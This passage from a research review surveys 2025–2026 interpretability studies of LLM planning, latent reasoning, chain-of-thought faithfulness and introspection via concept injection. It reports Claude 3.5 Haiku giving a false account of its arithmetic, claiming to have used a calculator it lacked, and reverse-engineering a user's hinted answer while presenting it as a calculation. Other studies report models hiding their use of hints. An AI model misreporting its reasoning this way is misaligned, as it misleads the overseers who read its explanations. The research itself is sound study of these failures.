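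However, when Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma-3-27B's attention to either the line break or the last word, the model could still plan well using the other. Rhyming broke down only when they blocked both.

Ma and Rui count any word with the right sound, so their experiment does not show that the model had settled on "appear". Maar and colleagues tried to steer models from the line break towards one of two rhyming words, "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. The larger model may therefore hold some information about the particular word, but most of the open-model evidence concerns a rhyme sound. In Claude, by contrast, researchers found separate features for "rabbit" and "habit".

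### A replication that moved the planning site

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, at first reported finding Claude's planning site in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. One test poem lacked only its final word:

"She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage"

Jacopin suppressed features for words rhyming with "about" and added a feature for "around", at one token position at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 until the final position, where it jumped to 0.457. The curve looked just like Claude's, flat with a single spike.

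But Claude's spike was at the line break, before the model had written any of the line, whereas Jacopin's was immediately before the missing word. A feature that promotes "around" should have its greatest effect there in any model, including one that improvises. In a revision of July 2026, Jacopin acknowledged the difference and reported that the line break had no causal effect in either model. The replication now shows only that the intervention works at a single position.

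Jacopin's follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), tested four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, using six sets of open transcoders. Even random directions tended to have their largest effect at the final position, though that effect was far smaller. This time Jacopin also had the models write whole lines while steering them at the line break. In one set of 720 lines, the injected word became the first word of the line 703 times, and the rhyme at the end did not change. The feature evidently affected the next word but not the line's ending.

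This might only mean that Jacopin picked the wrong features, since he chose them for the words they promote, whereas the Anthropic researchers traced theirs back from a completed rhyme. His last experiment avoids this problem by using no transcoder. He replaced the whole activation at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. If these small models kept a plan at the line break that could redirect the rhyme by itself, this experiment should have detected it. Jacopin describes the result as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", which seems right, since Ma and Rui found nothing at the line break in small models either.

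### Why "universal" and "seldom" can both describe the evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from what happens at the last word of the first line. A poet might improvise the second line and look back at the first only when she needs a rhyme. If someone has changed "brick" to "pain" by then, she will end her line with something like "rain". The change affects her rhyme even though she never planned one, because it altered the word she looked back at.

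Both the Qwen3 graphs and the attention heads in Gemma-2-9B show models reading from the end of the first line while they write the second. So when steering the activation at the first line's last word changes the rhyme, the model may have been carrying a plan, or it may just have looked up information about the first line. Maar and colleagues count either as forward planning, because the activation encodes a property of the later word. Under that definition, it is unsurprising that every model that rhymes at all seems to plan forward.

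A change at the line break is somewhat better evidence, because the line break has no sound of its own and the model must have put the information there. But Gemma-3-27B might only be storing the sound of the previous word there. Showing that the model is preparing a rhyme requires looking at the words before the rhyme, and the two groups measured different things there.

Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line's own words could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered the model while it finished each second line. A phrase like "bathed in a golden" makes "light" much more likely when nothing else favors it, but may add little when the model already favors a word ending in "-ight". The regeneration test can therefore detect slight preparation that Hanna and Ameisen's comparison would miss. The regeneration test also removes only one word,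 so a model that begins preparing for the rhyme two words before the end could pass, though it could equally be said to plan very little.

This does not explain everything, because the new rhyme appeared well under half the time in Hanna and Ameisen's test. The steered line had plenty of room to do better than the original, but it did not. Their intervention may have been less complete, since they selected rhyme features by a rule that they say misses many of them, while a difference of averages includes whatever distinguishes the two sets of lines. Partly changing the rhyme might produce a line that suits neither sound well.

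The only real conflict is over whether the words Qwen3 models write under steering make the new rhyme more likely. Both groups studied these models, but neither applied both tests to the same lines, which would be the obvious way to find out.

Other results are compatible even though they seem to conflict. Jacopin's first paper reported that vectors made from differences of averages could not redirect a rhyme, although Maar and colleagues had used such vectors successfully in 23 models. But Jacopin added them just before the missing word, while Maar and colleagues added them at the end of the first line. Gemma-2-2B improvised "habit" in the sense that it had no early feature for that word, but it may still have kept track of the sound. Three groups studied the line break with different methods, and their results are consistent. The line break matters a good deal in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B,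 and hardly at all in the Qwen3 and Llama models.

### How far ahead, and in which models

It is settled that, in simple couplets, Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme sound at the line break and uses it to end the next line. Two groups found this with different prompts, and results from patching, steering and blocking attention all support it. The regeneration test also provides fair evidence that the sound affects the words leading up to the rhyme. It is not yet known whether the model chooses a specific word at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

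The influence can begin early. In one couplet, steering changed Gemma-3-27B's most likely next word from "it" to "all" right after "Now", the first word of the second line. But the next-word probabilities with and without steering were still similar overall there, and they diverged strongly only at a later comma. For most open models, the evidence supports preparation over one to three words, such as "an" for "accountant" or "sun" for "rain".

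Rhyme might be an unusual case, and the evidence of planning in other kinds of text is weaker. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B sometimes plans in programming tasks and sometimes improvises, even from one token to the next. Asked to arrange digits into the largest possible number, the model began its code with "digits" while a feature for "sort" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with "max" instead, never sorted the digits, and got the answer wrong. In some of their other examples, the earliest supposed planning feature was in the first layer, where a model has done little computation on the problem, so the intervention may only have disrupted the program. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes on written reasoning to predict upcoming text, up to eight tokens ahead. The predictions got worse with distance, except in regular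 tasks such as deciding whether a count is odd or even. A model's future output in regular tasks is predictable even without a plan, so the exception is weak evidence of long-range planning.

Within each family, larger models generally do better on these tests. But size isn't sufficient, because Llama-3.1-70B did not use the rhyme information at its line break, while the much smaller Gemma-2-9B did. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to plan. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and would have written "a", the training text still supplies "an", and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model has to continue from the words it chose earlier. They did not test this idea, but it could matter for frontier models, which receive a lot of this training.

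There is very little evidence on frontier models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested the carrot couplet again on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and used the difference between the two to steer Opus 4.6 at the line break.

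With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though neither rhymes with "grab it". This supports forward planning in the same way as the "green" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". The best published example, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", differs from the original in only one word besides the rhyme, so it provides almost no evidence about backward planning.

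This evidence comes from one couplet in one model, and was reported by the company that made the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not measure how often Opus 4.6 plans its rhymes, or apply anything like the regeneration test. None of these studies establishes whether a frontier model prepares for a point several sentences ahead, which is closer to what people usually mean by planning.

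## 2025–2026: Unstated reasoning steps and the reasons models give

To complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "Austin" immediately. Two different processes could produce this answer. The model may first identify the state as Texas, as a person would, or it may have learned from similar sentences in training that "capital", "state" and "Dallas" go with "Austin".

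The steps a model writes out may not be how it reached its answer. People tend to read them as the reasons for the answer, and some safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading them. Checking a written reason means comparing it with what the network did, including any steps the written reason leaves out.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues examined the Dallas question in the same study that found Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyme plans. They again drew an attribution graph and then tested it by changing features in the model itself. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, although the prompt never mentions Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capital cities. The Texas features and the capital-city features both contributed to features that promote "Austin".

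Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it give an answer that wasn't a capital. The model therefore seems to handle the place and the kind of answer separately, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised a response to the whole phrase.

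The researchers got better evidence by swapping one state's features for another's. They changed "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt and noted which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer, so the model was apparently looking up the capital of whichever state its activations represented. Swaps to places that are not US states sometimes required activating the new features more strongly.

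Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps. Both routes can raise the score of "Austin" at once, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes to the ordinary answer. The researchers pushed the suppressed features below zero, so a step that redirected the answer in the experiment could still have only a minor influence normally.

In a medical example from the same study, the answer is less likely to be a stock phrase. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and high blood pressure, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which one other symptom a doctor should check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't mention the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model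 suggested decreased appetite instead. That symptom fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, another diagnosis represented in the model's activations.

Later papers tested more capitals. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tested swaps between Texas and the 49 other states in Gemma 2. Steering the features for the city, the state or the capital could redirect the answer. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) examined 100 such questions, half about US states and half about countries. An automatic method found features for the intermediate place in 97 of the graphs, and human reviewers found them in two more. These counts do not measure how often the answer depended on the intermediate step.

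### Two-step questions that models get wrong

Capitals may be an easy case. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) tested 45,595 prompts that combine two facts, covering 52 types of combination. At most 23% of the types (about 12) showed strong evidence of unwritten two-step reasoning, meaning that it occurred in more than 80% of cases. Across all types, the evidence did not suggest that models reason this way very often.

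A model can also retrieve the intermediate fact and then fail to use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) says studies of models' internals have repeatedly found that the early layers identify the right person or place, but the later layers often do not use it.

A model may answer a two-step question about real facts from memory, since its training text could contain the question itself. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on pairs of statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always in separate documents. The combined question for this pair is where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training also included the combined question, with and without written steps, so that the models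 could learn how to answer it. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

The models had learned the individual facts and usually combined them correctly when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they didn't. The two models whose training the researchers could follow in detail even gave the right answer about the same probability as an answer taken at random from another question.

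The order of the layers does not seem to explain this. A transformer has to find Russ's spouse before it can look up her birthplace, so the marriage has to be stored in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If training stored the facts in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50% rather than at chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training roughly the first 12 layers on marriages and the next 12 on birthplaces. The model still failed, as did a version with extra training that rewarded it for representing the spouse partway through the network.

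The same models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from their original training. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. It could not have memorised the answer, because nobody had written about Kevin before. These models can therefore do two-step reasoning without writing it out, but their success depends heavily on how they learned the facts.

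Models sometimes fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of general text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, named another person born in the same year as each, and asked for the birth year of one of these others. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Balesni and colleagues' models were trained on two-step questions, which may explain some of the difference in results.

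It is settled that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas and uses it to find the capital when given the Dallas prompt. This counts as reasoning if the word means only combining two facts through an intermediate result. But it is little evidence of how well the model answers two-step questions in general. Balesni and colleagues found that the performance gap between answering with and without written steps may be narrowing in larger models, but they measured this on real-world facts, so the improvement could partly come from better memory.

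### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can also add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that it does this neither by recalling memorised sums nor by adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

The researchers recorded which features were active at the equals sign in each of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features responded to approximate size, and others to last digits. For 36 + 59, the attribution graph shows two parallel paths that together give 95. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and activates a feature for sums near 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

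Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the closest to the rough estimate of 92 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away. As long as the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, the last digit is enough to identify the right answer, so the model doesn't need to carry. It uses a memorised table only for adding single digits.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One passage cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9, whose sum ends in 8, made the model write 1998. This is good causal evidence that the feature supplies the last digit of a sum.

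The researchers then asked the model for 36 + 59 in a conversation and, after it answered, asked how it got there. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this answer showed the same two paths as before. The model did combine 6 with 9, as it said, but the graph contains no carry and no separate addition of the tens. Graphs miss part of what a model does, so the missing carry is weaker evidence than the two paths that are present. Still, the two parallel calculations in the graph do not match the single column-by-column procedure the model described.

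Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, and it learned to add by being trained to predict the right number, so nothing required its explanation to match its method. Researchers have also tested whether models can ever report their internal states accurately, by planting states for them to report.

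### A real calculation, an invented one and one done backwards

The model explained the sum after answering, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out steps before answering, so it can read and use them. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it would calculate this from the square root of 64, and the graph shows that it did.

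In another case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot easily compute. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which was false because it had no access to one. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, only what looks like a guess, but the researchers could not rule out some hidden calculation, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

The third prompt asked the model to multiply the same cosine by 5, but the user also said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it worked backward from the user's 4, dividing by 5, and wrote the result as if it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. The cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 alone would not have looked very suspicious.

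The researchers also varied the answer the user suggested. The model's reasoning consistently ended at that answer in the cosine problem, but in the square-root problem the model always gave 8 as the square root of 64, though with some second-guessing.

Varying the suggestion is a behavioural test, and researchers have run similar tests on a larger scale. They ask a question with and without a hint and look for cases where the model switches to the hinted answer but its response doesn't mention the hint. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) summarises one such evaluation, in which responses disclosed the use of the hint in fewer than 20% of samples.

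A test like this can show that a hint affected the answer and that the reasoning left it out, but not how the hint had its effect. The model might have changed its answer at the last moment, or the hint might have led it to check its work and find a real mistake. In this case, the internal evidence shows that the hint determined an intermediate number in the supposed calculation. Examining a model's internals can also expose a false explanation when the prompt contains no hint, as with the sum of 36 and 59.

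Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it cannot show why the model used the user's answer in the first place. The researchers also chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, so an auditor who did not know what to look for would have a harder job.

### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes any reasoning, that reasoning cannot be how it reached the answer. Several groups have therefore tried to predict the final answer from the model's activations before the reasoning starts.

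Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their probe reads the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning begins. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
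| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe works best on questions where written reasoning helps least, as we would expect if the model can answer the easier questions immediately but has to work out the logical ones as it writes.

Models could still change an answer they had formed early. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed their answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they supplied reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, all five models changed their answers more than half the time on questions about anachronisms, where the probes had done best.

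Steering along the probe's direction often changed the answer, and some models then generated false claims that supported the new one. One generated the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, Cox and colleagues steered at every token the model generated, including those that state the answer, so part of the effect may have come from directly making "yes" or "no" more likely.

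Those models had not been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. In GPT-OSS 20B, which had, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed few answers. Cox and colleagues suspect that models trained this way determine more of the answer while generating text.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got stronger results from two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used probes to predict whether a model would call a software tool or reply without one. The AUROC was above 0.90 before the first word of reasoning, for both models and on both sets of test questions. It fell early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly perfect by the end. The probes' predictions before and after the reasoning agreed in more than 80% of cases, so the decision may have changed during the reasoning in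 some of the others.

At the strongest setting, steering changed 11% to 79% of the decisions the models made with reasoning, depending on the model, the test set and the direction. An unrelated steering vector changed none. In one example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The steered Qwen3-4B set the volume to 100 and generated an argument that this was what the user wanted. Here too, the steering continued while the model wrote, so the results do not isolate the effect of a decision made beforehand.

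A probe could also predict tool calls before the model has decided anything, by detecting whether any available tool suits the request. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the text helps check for this. *Why2Speak* (2026) made this comparison for models that choose between acting and abstaining, and the results showed no sign of an early decision. The probes had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about the same as the text-only classifier's 0.631, and reached 0.976 only at the end.

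### Confident answers that change later

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer throughout the written reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Their probe combines activations from all the tokens so far, because single-token probes did little better than chance. They compared the probe with another language model, which they used to judge whether the same text had reached an answer yet.

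On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe could predict the final answer long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved at more similar rates. In DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the benchmarks was smaller.

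In 215 of 522 MMLU answers from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and stayed there. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

In a contrasting example, the question was what a line of code prints in Python 3, and the probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its confidence rose to 90% as the reasoning went through the options. At step 38 the reasoning identified the difference between the two versions, and both the reasoning and the probe switched to another answer, so the earlier 90% confidence did not mean the answer was settled. Across the MMLU answers, expressions of doubt or sudden insight were about half as frequent per step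 when the probe was confident throughout, so such words often seem to reflect real uncertainty.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point after which the answer stops changing. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence, p. A guess counts as confident if p is above

threshold = p₀ + ½ × (pₙ − p₀)

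where p₀ is the confidence with no reasoning and pₙ the confidence after all n sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises p the most. Say p₀ is 0.20 and the confidence after four sentences is 0.25, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.94, with a wrong guess at 0.70. The threshold is 0.57, so the wrong guess counts as confident, but the boundary is the fourth sentence, where p rises by 0.64.

Such wrong turns were common in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to mathematics problems, and the model's average confidence in the guesses it later gave up was 0.69. After the boundary, it rarely changed its answer. The boundary came after 43–68% of the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b and 13–23% in Gemma 4, depending on the task. Scalena and colleagues left out problems the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, so these figures cover only problems where reasoning made a large difference.

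They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, it stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs. The earlier steps clearly matter more, but changing half the numbers after the boundary still changed the answer in 28% of runs, which does not fit the claim that the later steps have almost no influence. Some of those changes may have altered a sentence that stated the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model given a finished chain of reasoning tends to copy the answer stated in it instead of following the steps. When models wrote their own reasoning and reached the right answer, though, stopping them after the first step gave that answer in under 5% of trials.

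### What an answer probe may be reading

A probe that finds an answer partway through the reasoning may only be picking up the next word. Just before a model writes "Alice", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name, even if the model is about to rule her out. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. At the token before the model first named a wrong candidate, they trained separate probes of the same design to predict the next name and the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the next-name probe was right 96.6% of the time (23.4% for guessing), and the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time (18.6% for guessing).

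They also replaced the activation at that point with one from just before the model named a different candidate. The next name changed to match in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, about as often as with no replacement. Detecting "Alice" with a probe at those positions would have been little help in predicting the model's final answer.

The result was reversed in Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its own by 23. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than the correct one. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe together,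 so they cannot tell which change caused the difference.

Their counterexample resolves the worry about the next word in one setting, but the model's answer could still change later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) shows that, in arithmetic, probes could read the carries from activations at the prompt, before any reasoning. Yet the answer the model gave when interrupted changed a good deal as it wrote, and usually became reliably correct only near the end. To show that a model has decided on an answer, researchers would need to show that it already prefers that answer and that further reasoning doesn't change it.

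### From one false explanation to a rate

One sum is enough to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can give a false account of its own arithmetic. But Lindsey and colleagues selected both this example and the cosine examples from their successes, so these examples can't show how often the model does so.

The larger studies don't measure how often models give false explanations. DeepSeek-R1 was confident early in 215 of 522 answers (41%), but that doesn't mean 41% of its explanations were false. Reasoning written after a decision is false only if it misdescribes how the decision came about. Someone who sees at once that a sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima is an anachronism can then write down the reason that convinced her. DeepSeek-R1 arguably did misdescribe its decision when it wrote that it still had to recall a term. Hint tests come closer to measuring false explanations, but they count only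 omissions, and only where researchers have planted a hint. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) looks for early commitment without hints, though its evidence from activations is preliminary.

Estimating how often models give false explanations would require a random sample of explanations and a method that works on nearly all of them. Suppose researchers drew 100 at random, could clearly judge only 25 of them using attribution graphs, and found that 10 of those were false. The other 75 could all be true or all be false, so the share of false explanations in the sample could be anywhere from 10% to 85%.

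## 2025–2026: Whether models can report their own internal states

If you ask a language model what it is thinking, it will usually give a fluent answer. The answer proves little about the model's internal states, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and it can imitate them whatever is happening inside it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a sensible-sounding but false account of how it added 36 and 59.

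Researchers with access to a model's internals can check its reports about them. For example, they can add the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations and leave the prompt unchanged. If the model reliably reports the change, the information must come from its activations, because nothing in the prompt is about bread.

### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models could detect a concept added to their activations, a method he calls concept injection. Anthropic first published the results in October 2025. To get a vector for "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network,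 and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In injection trials he added the vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply, and in control trials he added nothing.

A model steered towards bread tends to write about bread, and it could then read its own words and infer that something was wrong. A reply therefore counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The reply also had to make sense and name the concept correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies.

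Over 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at its best settings, which were a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and a vector multiplied by 2 or 4. Opus 4 did about as well, and the seven other released Claude models did worse. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, so the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 3%, still far below Opus 4.1's 20% success rate.

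Most trials failed. The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones took over the reply, so that a model injected with "dust" claimed to see a speck of it. In one trial with "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the injection had clearly affected its reply. Even successful replies contain details that nobody can verify, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

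### Disowning a word

Users can write part of a model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. He then repeated the test, adding a vector for "bread" to Claude's activations at the earlier sentence. Claude became more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

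Planting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, and neither did planting "bread" after the prefilled word. Claude's answer therefore depended on what its activations contained before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. In Opus 4.1, it peaked slightly over halfway through the network. Planting the concept at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts was ineffective, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

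Claude's claim that it had meant to say "bread" was false. The experiment shows that such a claim depends on an earlier internal state, which is why researchers can induce a false claim by changing that state. It is less clear that the state is an intention. The injection may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looked like a reasonable response. Lindsey tested whether the model could still copy the sentence, to check that the injection had not simply replaced the text, but a model could copy the sentence correctly and still associate it with bread.

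### Saying yes to anything

Steering might make a model that normally denies having injected thoughts say yes just by making it more agreeable or less sure of itself. The model would then seem to detect injections with no false alarms. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, describe an experiment by Godet in which steering made Mistral-22B more inclined to say yes to the injection question and, to a similar degree, to questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, also found that injections can push a model towards yes.

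Lindsey had tested for a bias toward answering yes by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The injections did not make it say yes more often. This rules out a general bias in Opus 4.1 at the strength he used, but not one that affects only strange questions about injected thoughts.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) looked for that narrower bias in Qwen3-235B by asking the steered model whether *another* model had received an injection. For injections at many layers, it answered yes as often as it did about itself, so its answers there are no evidence of introspection. For injections at other layers, it answered yes more often about itself. At one of those layers, 29% of the time the steered model reported feeling as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time it reported that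 Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so bias explains part of the effect but probably not all of it.

Asking the model where the concept was injected is a cleaner way to exclude the bias. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labelled positions and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with a label or "none", and they scored only the first word of its answer. The table gives averages over six sets of labels.

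| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time, and a tendency to say yes would not help a model pick the right position. Random vectors of the same size did not produce accurate answers, so a large disturbance is not enough to produce them. However, Zou and colleagues used only concepts that each model had located well in earlier trials, so the rates for ordinary concepts are probably lower. LLaMA also gave false alarms very often with some labels. When the labels were shuffled digits, it correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

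Locating a disturbance may not require much self-knowledge either. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered. The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, was right 89.6% of the time when they injected a strong vector at the first layer, and 37.7% when they injected it at layer 6. But even in a network with random weights, a linear probe at the end of the prompt could identify the altered sentence with 37.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 11.1%. Attention spreads traces of the disturbance to later tokens even without training. A trained model might read off such a trace, so its success gives us little reason to trust its other self-reports, such as its account of how it solved a problem.

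### Noticing a disturbance and guessing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the original experiment with 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, Qwen reported an injection between 3.6% and 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, and Llama between 4.3% and 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models named the right concept much less often, with Qwen correct in at most 13.9% of cases and Llama in at most 12.9%.

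The models' wrong guesses suggest that they often had no information about which concept was injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

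Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model detects that something is unusual, and then names the right concept only because continued steering makes it write about that concept. Three further experiments support this:

- They put the concept into the conversation beforehand, by replacing the model's initial "Ok" with a word such as "Bread". In Qwen this raised correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%.
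- They stopped steering before the model began its reply. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
- They recorded when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones after 15 to 43 words.

The original Claude experiment also steered the model throughout its reply, so the same explanation may apply to some of the concepts Claude named correctly. Lindsey considers the naming unsurprising once the model has noticed an injection. When he used random vectors, which stand for no known concept, Opus 4.1 still reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, although the vectors had to be much larger.

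Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, provide some evidence on the other side. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by injecting a concept only during an earlier part of the conversation, so the model had to rely on stored activations when it answered. It reported the injection 0.3% of the time by default and 39.9% of the time when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. The stored activations also carried information about which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of steering can persist and influence word choice without the model recognising the cause. The experiment does show that a model can detect an injection even when the steering stops before it replies.

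### How Gemma detects an injection

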